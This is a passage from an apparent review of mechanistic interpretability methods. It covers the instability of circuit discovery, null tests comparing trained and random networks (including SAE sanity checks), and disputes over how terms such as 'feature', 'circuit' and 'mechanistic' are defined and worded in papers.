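With circuits, the usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 contain 150 distinct edges in total, so their index is 50/150, or 0.33. They would have to share 89 edges to reach an index of 0.8.

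Méloux and colleagues followed the variation through each stage of circuit discovery, starting with the effects of individual edges. When they calculated each edge's exact effect in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they used the gradient approximation that most researchers rely on, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

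Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but what remains can still change which edges are kept. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, the researcher's estimates of each have a standard error of 0.10, and the circuit can include only one. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the weaker edge will have the higher estimate about 36% of the time. The circuit diagram will then be different, even though the model is the same and the two edges have nearly equal effects. A real network has thousands of edges, so many will be close to the cut-off.

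Méloux and colleagues then drew new sets of prompts at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and repeated the whole procedure on each set. They used three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The average Jaccard index was 0.56, which for equal-sized circuits means sharing about 72 edges in 100. Newly generated prompts gave 0.79 and paraphrased prompts 0.80. Oddly, new prompts produced more consistent circuits than resampled ones, even though resampling is supposed to imitate drawing new prompts. The team didn't paraphrase the prompts for one task, so these averages may not be strictly comparable.

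Changing the settings had larger effects, though they are easy to overinterpret. On the task about Mary and John in the chat version of Llama 3.2, one scoring method produced a circuit with an index of only 0.07 against the median circuit. But both circuits were small, with nine and six edges, and they shared one of 14 distinct edges. The circuits for this task also disagreed with the full model on at least about 70% of prompts, so none of them was a good explanation. The results were more worrying on a task that asks for a later year than the one in the prompt. Two circuits that each disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts had an index of 0.09. They had 10 and 28 edges, so the index could have been as high as 0.36, but they shared only three edges.

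Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers resample their prompts at least 100 times and call a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8. They present the 0.8 threshold as a starting point for discussion. Reporting the index would be an improvement whatever threshold people choose.

### Better scores and separate templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reply that part of the variation comes from how researchers score edges. The standard method averages the gradient over equal steps from one prompt to the other and multiplies that average by the total change in the edge's activation. Suppose there are two steps. The activation rises by 2.7 in the first, where the gradient is 0, and by 0.3 in the second, where the gradient is 1. The edge has raised the output by 0.3, but the standard method multiplies the total change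 of 3 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gets 1.5. Wu and colleagues multiply each step's change by that step's gradient and add the results, which gives the correct 0.3. In their plots for two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, circuits found this way agreed across samples at least as well as those from the standard method, and often better.

They also show that large differences in faithfulness between individual prompts can be harmless. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's. If switching between two prompts changes the full model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the circuit's change is 21 times as large, but the difference is only 0.2. The worst scores usually came from prompts where the full model's output barely changed.

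Better scoring doesn't make circuits consistent across paraphrased prompts. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement. The prompts fell into two groups according to their sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Averaging over both groups would produce a circuit diagram that depends on how many prompts of each kind the researcher included.

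So a single circuit for "subject-verb agreement" may not exist in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues go further and doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. They describe a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one sentence, but patching it on another sentence encouraged singular verbs. They also checked whether circuits for different templates merge in OpenAI's weight-sparse models. These circuits overlapped more in the sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the sparser models may simply reuse the same few neurons for everything.

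They take the two groups as a sign that the model has redundant algorithms for one task. That doesn't follow from the edges alone, because two sets of heads could carry out the same steps. There is some evidence of this in the task about Mary and John, where backup heads take over the copying when researchers remove the name movers. The six groups of units behind Claude's answer about the capital of Texas also reappeared among Llama's neurons, although Arora and colleagues chose their groups by hand and already knew what Lindsey and colleagues had found. To test the idea on subject-verb agreement, researchers could label the heads in each circuit by what they do, such as finding the subject or passing on its number, and compare the labels instead of the edges. They could then copy a signal such as "plural" from one template's circuit into the other's and see whether the verb changes.

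### Keeping only the parts that survive

Another remedy is to leave out unstable components. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete a random part of the data, find a circuit, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit only if it appears in nearly all the runs. Components that appear in some runs but not others count as undecided and are left out. They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, adding, removing or replacing up to a certain number of examples would not change the status of any component the method has ruled in or out. That number is one with their usual settings for images, and it can reach 59 for language tasks with more data.

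In the image classifier ResNet-101, the resulting circuits used about 34% of the channels, compared with 70% for ordinary circuits. On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, they had 38% to 75% fewer edges and still got every answer right. For each of 100 kinds of image, the team repeated the procedure 40 times with new random deletions and got very similar circuits, with an average Jaccard index of 0.973. Saving the scores for each image kept the computation to about 2.4 times that of finding one circuit.

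Every run behind the 0.973 used the same network and the same images, so the figure shows that 1,000 random deletions are enough to average out their randomness. It doesn't show that a retrained network would have the same circuit. Finding the circuit again from a different collection of images is a more informative test. In that test, certified circuits usually agreed better than ordinary ones, though both varied a lot on one of the four collections.

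The accuracy results also look better than they are. Anani and colleagues score the circuit for crocodiles only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. On one set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Circuits that do so much better than the full network are unlikely to describe it faithfully. Leaving out unstable parts can also remove parts the network uses. If a head matters only for an uncommon sentence template, random deletions may cause it to enter and leave the circuit, and the method would drop it.

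### What instability says about the network

These experiments all left the network unchanged, so the instability shows that the method, data and settings together did not determine which units were found, not that networks lack natural parts. This still undermines some common claims, such as calling a latent for deception part of the model after training one SAE, because that latent might not have appeared with another seed. A researcher could still claim that steering with the latent changes the model's behaviour, since the intervention worked whether or not the latent reappears.

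Méloux and colleagues make a similar distinction for circuits. Their measurements are consistent with several explanations being equally good in principle, but noise from having too few prompts would produce similar measurements. To separate the two, researchers could use one template and accurate scores to find circuits from 100 prompts, then 1,000, then 10,000. If noise is the cause, the Jaccard index should rise towards 1. If the model really has several adequate circuits, the index may level off below 1 while the results fall into distinct groups, each of which reproduces the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues saw hints of such groups in GPT-2 small, but a few edges near the cut-off could also have produced them.

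Experiments have not yet established whether the dictionary latents that reappear are the correct ones. In the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, the latents that reappeared did match the true features, but the data had only 32 dimensions and 100 features. Researchers could plant known features in a much larger network and check whether the latents that reappear despite changes of seed, size and training text match the planted features. In an ordinary language model, they could take latents that reappear after all three changes and latents that appear only once, match the two sets for how often they are active, and use each set to predict the effects of new interventions. If the reappearing latents give no better predictions, they probably reappear because of what SAEs learn easily.

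## Whether the methods can tell a trained network from a random one

Latents that reappear in every run could still reflect the input text or the way SAEs work, rather than anything the network learned. Researchers can check this with a null test, which applies the same method to something with no learned structure, such as a network with random weights. If descriptions of latents score 0.9 in a trained network and 0.5 in random ones, training must account for the difference. A score of 0.9 in both wouldn't be evidence of learned structure, even if every description were accurate.

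### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

The best-known null test in neuroscience is *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, in which Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested each voxel, a small block of the scan, for a change in signal while a photograph was showing. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed at the usual threshold of $p < 0.001$, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

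At that threshold, a voxel with no real change still passes about once in 1,000 tests, so the expected number of false positives is

$$8{,}064 \times 0.001 \approx 8.$$

If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.999^{8064}$, or 99.97%. Neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so false positives tend to cluster, and 16 is not a surprising number. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive at 5%, each voxel would need $p < 0.05/8{,}064$, or about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used two less severe corrections, and no active voxels remained. For the journal version, they counted 260 relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 and found that 67 had not corrected for multiple tests.

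The comparison with interpretability is loose. Correcting for multiple tests fixed the salmon result, but it wouldn't fix most of the results below, because their average score is high even for latents picked at random. Like the salmon study, though, the experiments below run a method where it should find nothing.

### Saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this logic to saliency maps, which are supposed to show the parts of an image that drove a classifier's decision. In one test, they replaced a network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

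A map that explains the decision should change in both tests. Maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the output, changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

Some other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, so a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. For a white digit on a black background, the resulting map shows the digit's outline even if the network is random. Adebayo and colleagues found that randomising the weights scrambled the signs of these scores but left the outline, which a viewer could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

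*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result depends on the images. If an image contains one object, almost any map will highlight it. When the paper used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed the test. So a method can fail a null test because the inputs make the test hard to pass, and the same may be true of SAEs.

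### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used three random versions of each model. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, but kept the trained embeddings in one of them. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each token, even when the token repeated.

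Heap and colleagues picked 100 latents at random from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them. They then scored each description by how well Llama could use it to tell excerpts with the right tokens marked from excerpts with the wrong tokens marked. The score is an AUROC, so 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the paper's examples, individual latents scored between 0.46 and 0.57 for the control and between 0.63 and 0.99 for the trained model.

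Poor descriptions can also score fairly well. One latent in the trained model was active on "Procter" in "Procter & Gamble". Llama described it as responding to fragments of words, and this description scored 0.71.

The random models did well because a random transformer still preserves information about its input. The word "trainers" has the same embedding wherever it appears, and the residual stream carries that vector forward. The SAE for the largest model had about 262,000 latents, roughly five for every token in the vocabulary, so it could easily have a separate latent for a common word. In the untrained model, one latent was active on "trainers" and another on "papers", which made them easy to describe.

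To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is zero if the latent is active on only one token and rises as its activity spreads to more. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained model had latents that were both active on many different tokens and accurately described. The SAEs had therefore found something different in the trained model, but the average score didn't reflect this.

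There were other exceptions. The random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer. Heap and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Words already separate many concepts in a text, but a useful chess concept, such as a fork, may not correspond to anything so simple in the input.

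### How structure survives random weights

A little algebra shows why random weights can leave sparse structure intact. Suppose an activation is $h = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of the features, most of them zero, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wh = (WD)\,z.$$

The features and their strengths are the same, and only the directions have changed. An SAE trained on $Wh$ could therefore find the same features as one trained on $h$.

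Random networks with nonlinear layers may also create some apparent sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random two-layer MLP, SAEs could describe the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. The same happened with Gaussian noise, which has no features to preserve. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparsity or creating it matters more in transformers.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

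Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so a dictionary can't be checked against them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. They measured how well an SAE recovered each feature by the cosine similarity between that feature and the closest latent.

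In the easier setting, all the features were equally common. Three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features: JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which fixes the average number of active latents rather than the number on each input) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes). With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them, and the other three designs had learned a different description of the data. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit on active latents allows fewer alternative descriptions.

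In the harder setting, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common.

This is less serious than it sounds. With this distribution of frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. A dictionary could miss more than half the features and still describe most activations well. But you couldn't tell from the explained variance that the rare features were missing, and those may be the ones a safety team needs.

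The artificial space was also crowded. If 20 random directions are active in 100 dimensions, projecting onto one of them picks up interference from the other 19, typically of size $\sqrt{19/100} \approx 0.44$, compared with a signal of about 1. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so their interference may be smaller. But the artificial features were independent, which should have made them easier to find. TopK again did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features. With 100 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the others.

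### Dictionaries frozen at random values

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real models, mainly Gemma 2 2B. Here the network was trained and the dictionary was partly random. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction is random and never changes. The encoder can still learn when each latent should be active. The main results use directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations, so even these contain some information about the network.
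- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine which inputs excite each latent. Training can change only the threshold for activity and the directions in the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher. The encoder learns freely.

The team chose the third baseline after observing how an ordinary SAE changed during training. Only 5% of the way through, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its directions had barely changed.

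In the headline comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 for the accuracy of automatic labels, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The editing test tries to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing what it says about the language spoken there. But no single baseline achieved all these scores, as the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents show:

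| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labelling and probing depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The frozen decoder's 0.69 for probing therefore came from an encoder that had learned normally. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for these two tests, and it did clearly worse, scoring 0.64 for probing, where chance is 0.50. Only about 30% of its latents had labels that scored above 0.7. A large dictionary can still beat chance at probing with a random encoder, because among 73,728 latents that respond to random directions, some will partly track almost any concept.

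The soft-frozen decoder did best at editing, but it isn't really random. Suppose a latent starts along a random direction $r$ and training pulls it towards a true feature $f$. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, $r$ and $f$ will be almost perpendicular, so the latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f.$$

This satisfies the limit, since its cosine with $r$ is 0.8, but its cosine with $f$ is 0.6. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$, and conclude that the score can't come from finding meaningful directions. Their calculation rules out a close match, but a latent could still learn a direction substantially aligned with the feature.

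Their own results fit this explanation. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most about 0.31 with a new feature, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With the directions completely frozen, it was 0.56.

The editing scale also makes the scores look closer than they are. The score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone, so a method that changed nothing would score 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.527. Because the trained SAE barely worked there, the benchmark could hardly have shown an advantage for training.

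"Match" is too strong for these results. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with only three runs of each. Korznikov and colleagues are right that a high score on these benchmarks isn't enough to show that a dictionary has found a network's features. They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

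### Explanations as estimates

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, to be reported with its uncertainty and tested against stated alternatives. Researchers would begin by specifying which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will allow, and how they will measure errors. For a circuit, the questions might be what the model outputs when particular heads are removed, the allowed explanations might be subgraphs, and the error might be the difference in output probabilities. The best explanation $e$ is the one with the lowest average error,

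$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer from } e\big)\big],$$

where $q$ is a question and $D$ measures the error. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the task isn't identifiable.

Their null test repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

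With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network does as well as the trained one, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Méloux and colleagues compared probes on BERT with probes on versions of the model with random weights. Probes for whether a film review is positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. This is probably because the probe used an average over all the words in the review. Even with random weights, the word "terrible" has a consistent effect on that average, which a linear classifier can learn. The test removed many positive results, but probes for parts of speech still passed at the middle layers.

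Failing the test doesn't show that BERT has no representation of sentiment, since a comparison with 20 networks can easily miss a real difference. The salmon study's multiple-comparisons problem also applies here, because BERT has 12 layers and each one is a separate test. A Bonferroni correction would require $p < 0.05/12$, which is impossible with fewer than 239 random networks. Using that many may be practical for probes but not for large SAEs, since Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one GPU for each version of their largest model.

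The choice of random network also determines what a pass means. Beating a completely random network shows only that training mattered somewhere. In a third experiment, on the locations of places, Méloux and colleagues kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone contained some information about latitude and longitude, and the final trained layers did better than random ones. This is evidence that the later layers contribute something, which a comparison with a fully random model could not have shown.

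### Separating the two readings

Defenders of SAEs can accept all these measurements. A latent for "trainers" in a random network correctly describes the network's activations, because the input has that structure. A test that gives the same score to a latent for one word and a latent for an abstract idea provides little evidence about whether the abstract latent is genuine. Interventions can provide further evidence. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent, the model predicted Arabic text less well. But interventions also need null tests, because sufficiently flexible alignment maps can fit an algorithm even to an untrained model.

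A less favourable reading is that most well-labelled latents reflect the text and the size of the dictionary, and only a few represent anything the network learned to compute. To decide between the two readings, researchers could look at properties that no single token reveals, such as whether a quotation is still open. They would train SAEs on a trained network and on random networks with the same embeddings, then compare only latents that are active equally often and on an equally wide range of tokens. If descriptions of the trained network's latents still predict activity on new text much better than those from the random networks, the SAEs have found learned structure that the usual scores are too coarse to show. If the difference disappears, the high scores probably come from the text.

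Random networks can't be used to test causal effects, because they have no sensible output to change. Researchers could instead compare fully trained and frozen dictionaries on the same trained network, and check how well each latent's description predicts the effect of removing that latent. Heap and colleagues' entropy results suggest that at least some latents would pass the first test, but nobody has measured what proportion.

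## Whether "feature", "circuit" and "mechanism" are defined well enough to test

Researchers use "feature" for several different things, so they have to agree on a definition before they can count how many latents stand for features the network learned. "Circuit", "represents" and "mechanistic" are hardly clearer. Two people can accept all the same measurements and still disagree about whether a model "has a feature for deception", and another experiment won't settle the disagreement until they agree on what that phrase means.

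### Six meanings of "feature"

Joshi and colleagues list four kinds of object that interpretability researchers call features: neurons, directions, entries in an SAE's dictionary and nodes in a circuit. They define a feature more broadly themselves, as any subspace. Many researchers also use the word for a property of the input, such as being written in Arabic.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, switch between these senses within a paragraph. They describe features as interpretable properties that neurons encode, define them formally as directions, and add that each would ideally have its own neuron. Their example, a curve detector, is the thing that responds to curves rather than the property of containing a curve.

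The choice of definition can decide whether a claim is true. Suppose a network stores the days of the week on the circle described earlier, using two neurons that can take negative values. The claim that it has a feature for Tuesday, which sits at (0.62, 0.78), is true under some definitions of "feature" and false under others.

| What "feature" means | Is there one for Tuesday? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
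| A property of the input that the activations carry | Yes | Every day has its own point, so a classifier can pick out Tuesday |
| A neuron | No | The first neuron has the same value on Sunday, and the second is higher on Wednesday |
| A direction | It depends on the test | Projecting onto Tuesday's direction gives 1 for Tuesday, but also 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday |
| A dictionary latent | It depends on the SAE | Seven latents can include one for Tuesday, while four latents along the axes describe it with two |
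| A circuit node | It depends on the later layers | If nothing later reads these two neurons, no circuit includes them |
| Any subspace | Yes | The line through Tuesday's point is a subspace, as is every other line |

Two teams could agree on every activation and still publish opposite answers about whether a model has a feature for Tuesday, because they define "feature" differently. The broadest definition counts any subspace as a feature, so even a random network has features. Under that definition, finding a feature is not a discovery unless researchers also find out what the subspace means or does.

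Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend a distinction from philosophy that removes part of the confusion. It separates the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that carries it, from its content, which is what it is about. Here the content is Tuesday and the vehicle might be a direction. Researchers could then make progress on what a model represents without settling what carries it, or the reverse. But the distinction doesn't determine which vehicle to look for, so five of the six definitions in the table would still compete.

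### The strong feature hypothesis

Unclear terms also make it hard to test the idea behind most work on SAEs. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) separates several claims that people often treat as one. The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent many things as directions, and the strong form is that they represent everything this way. A further assumption is that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. If the strong form and this assumption are both true, a long enough list of features would describe the whole model, and a safety team could in principle check the model by going through the list.

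Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks there is good evidence for the weak form and doubts the rest. A network might keep a counter for how many times it has repeated some internal step. The counter would have a definite function, but nobody could identify that function by reading the texts on which the counter is most active.

Other knowledge may have no variable of its own. The chess program AlphaZero might prefer one move to another because it searched many later positions, in which case the reason lies in the whole search. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls this knowledge tacit. If a model's goals were tacit, a complete catalogue of its features could omit them.

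In a comment on his essay, Smith says that the circles Engels and colleagues found count against the version of the hypothesis in which every feature has one dimension. A defender could reply that features may have two dimensions, and later that they may be curved. Each reply might be right, but each makes the hypothesis harder to refute by experiment. Smith says that moving to a vaguer definition is common.

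The strong form predicts that large, well-tuned SAEs should converge on a fixed set of features. In 2024, Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Peng and colleagues have since found partial convergence, which lends the prediction some support but falls well short of a fixed set.

Reviewing the essay later, Smith wrote that it should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong. He now thinks one objection always ruled out versions in which every feature has a clear meaning. The objection is that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. This is a good argument against stopping at a label, but not against describing what later layers do with a direction, which is the kind of work Smith recommends.

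### What counts as a circuit or a representation

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a circuit formally. If the network is a graph $G = (V, E)$ of neurons and weighted connections, a circuit is a subgraph

$$C = (V_C, E_C), \qquad V_C \subseteq V,\quad E_C \subseteq E,$$

that contains a coherent computational process. The symbols are exact, but almost any selection of neurons satisfies them, so the definition depends on the word "coherent", which they leave undefined.

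They also say that circuits are minimal, which changes whether the backup heads count as part of the indirect-object circuit. The smaller circuit without these heads was highly faithful, so a minimal definition excludes them. Wang and colleagues included them, and they do belong under the completeness test.

For "represents", there is a more useful proposal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property if they meet all three:

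- Information: the activations carry enough information about the property for a probe to recover it.
- Use: removing that information makes the model worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: patching the information in from another input can make the model treat an input as having the property when it doesn't.

Philosophers include the possibility of error in their criteria for representation because a state that could never be wrong about harm would not be about harm. Suppose a latent is active on requests for poison recipes and on chemistry homework. It might represent harm, in which case its activation on the homework is an error, or it might represent toxic chemicals, in which case both activations are correct. The texts that activate it fit both interpretations. Activating the latent while the model processes a question about locks might help distinguish them, because the model should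 become more likely to refuse if the latent represents harm and more likely to mention chemicals if it represents toxic chemicals.

The criteria work best together. For example, the supposed carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B meets the information criterion. It also meets the misrepresentation criterion, because a swap could make the model add as if there were nothing to carry. But removing it hardly affected accuracy, so it fails the use criterion unless other parts of the model compensated. A researcher who relied on the swap alone would have concluded that the model represents the carry there.

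Testing whether a model uses a property also has problems. According to Williams and colleagues, Harding argues that the removal method Elazar and colleagues used on BERT can't distinguish the proposed property from others that occur with it.

### How "mechanistic" became a label

Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside a network. In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals qualifies. People also use the word for the work of one community, or for interpretability research in general. A study that trains a probe without intervening on the model is therefore mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one. Whether it is mechanistic in the community sense depends on whether the researchers belong to that community.

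Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" while studying image classifiers, and his team first used it publicly in 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which many people had begun to distrust. In computer vision, the methods were different. But language model researchers were already using probes, neuron analysis and interventions, so the circuits researchers' methods were no longer distinctive when they turned to language models in 2021.

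The two groups hardly talked at first. Until mid-2023 the newcomers published mostly on blogs and forums, where many academics never saw their work. When the newcomers began publishing at conferences, academics complained that they were rediscovering old results. But the new field was attracting students and money, and many of the same academics adopted its name.

By then the original boundary had largely disappeared. One popular guide counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the model-editing paper it credited with introducing the technique. Gradient-based attribution, from the family of methods Olah had wanted to leave behind, was common again.

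A stricter version of the narrow technical sense requires a complete causal path from input to output. This would exclude induction heads, one of the field's best-known findings. These attention heads help a model continue a sequence such as ABABA by finding an earlier A and attending to what came next. They explain one step, but not how the model recognises the repetition. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define the field much more broadly, as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand. Their definition doesn't mention causes, and they include methods that involve observing a network without intervening in it.

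### Two audits of wording

Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims from 50 papers. They gave each claim two scores based on Pearl's levels, one for the evidence its method can supply and one for the evidence its wording implies.

| Level | Methods | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probing, reading a latent's activity | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
| Intervention | Patching, ablation, steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
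| Counterfactual | Tests of necessity or uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) were worded at a higher level than the method. Most were one level too high, typically because researchers had patched a model and called the result "the circuit". In 23 cases the gap was two levels, as when researchers cited a probe as evidence of what a model "encodes". Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the pattern.

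"The circuit" may mean only the circuit that the authors found. When Joshi and colleagues excluded 12 claims that were too strong only because of conventional phrases like this, the rate fell to 47%.

Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and scored the claims under human oversight. When Joshi and colleagues checked 43 of the claims against the original papers, 16% needed corrections. Seven models then scored all the claims separately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, which was below the 0.6 threshold the team had set in advance. Individual models rated between 34% and 66% of the claims as too strong. Opus 4.5 rated 42% as too strong when the team reran it with a fixed prompt.

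The vocabulary is unsettled even in the team's own materials. Their coding rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. If the coding rules used the checklist's definition, evidence from a probe would support "X encodes Y", and some of the largest gaps would disappear.

Joshi and colleagues warn readers not to cite the rate as evidence that the field's findings are unreliable. One of the papers with inflated wording described an algorithm that a network had learned, and several groups have replicated its results. The audit measures how easily a reader could conclude more than the experiment supports.

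Lin and Liu looked for a section that states the assumptions behind a paper's causal claims. They found none in ten prominent papers, although six of the ten discussed some assumptions elsewhere. Two people then coded 30 papers, and neither recorded such a section in any of them. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and other metadata, so they could hardly tell what sections a paper contained. They also agreed on how much a paper disclosed for only 57% of the papers (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

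Lin and Liu's more interesting complaint is that authors report a high score on a measure such as faithfulness as if it showed that they had found the right mechanism. They counted this in 19 of the 30 papers under a strict rule and 26 under a looser one. Their coding may be too harsh, though. In the ten-paper audit, they recorded no test in Wang and colleagues' paper that could have proved its claims wrong. But the paper's completeness test could have done so, and Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of it.

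### Stating claims more carefully

The simplest remedy is to match verbs to evidence, so that someone who has only trained a probe writes "is decodable from" and not "represents". In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues also ask authors to name the quantity they measured, the alternatives they haven't ruled out and the conditions under which the result applies. This takes a few sentences, and it would help even if people never agree on what "encodes" means.

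Lin and Liu go further and want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it. Authors would also list their assumptions and, for each important one, say what evidence would count against it and how the conclusion would change if the assumption failed. Lin and Liu take econometrics as their example, where stating assumptions has given people something specific to dispute, though it hasn't ended disputes.

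For the indirect-object circuit, the list would include the assumption that the circuit contains every pathway for the task. The completeness test gives good reason to doubt that assumption, and readers who saw the two together would know how to interpret the phrase "the circuit". Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, which seems likely if reviewers check only that the section exists.

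Ayonrinde and Jaburi would instead define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it produces. These explanations must be about the network itself, not a larger system built around it. They must also refer to things that really exist in the network, give an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, and be falsifiable.

They also distinguish matching a model's outputs from matching its steps. If an explanation predicts the intermediate values $s_i$ at layer $i$, and the model's actual activations are $x_i$, the explanation is faithful in the stronger sense to the extent that

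$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i.$$

A table listing the sum of every pair of two-digit numbers could match a model's answers perfectly and still fail this test, because looking up an answer involves none of the model's intermediate steps.

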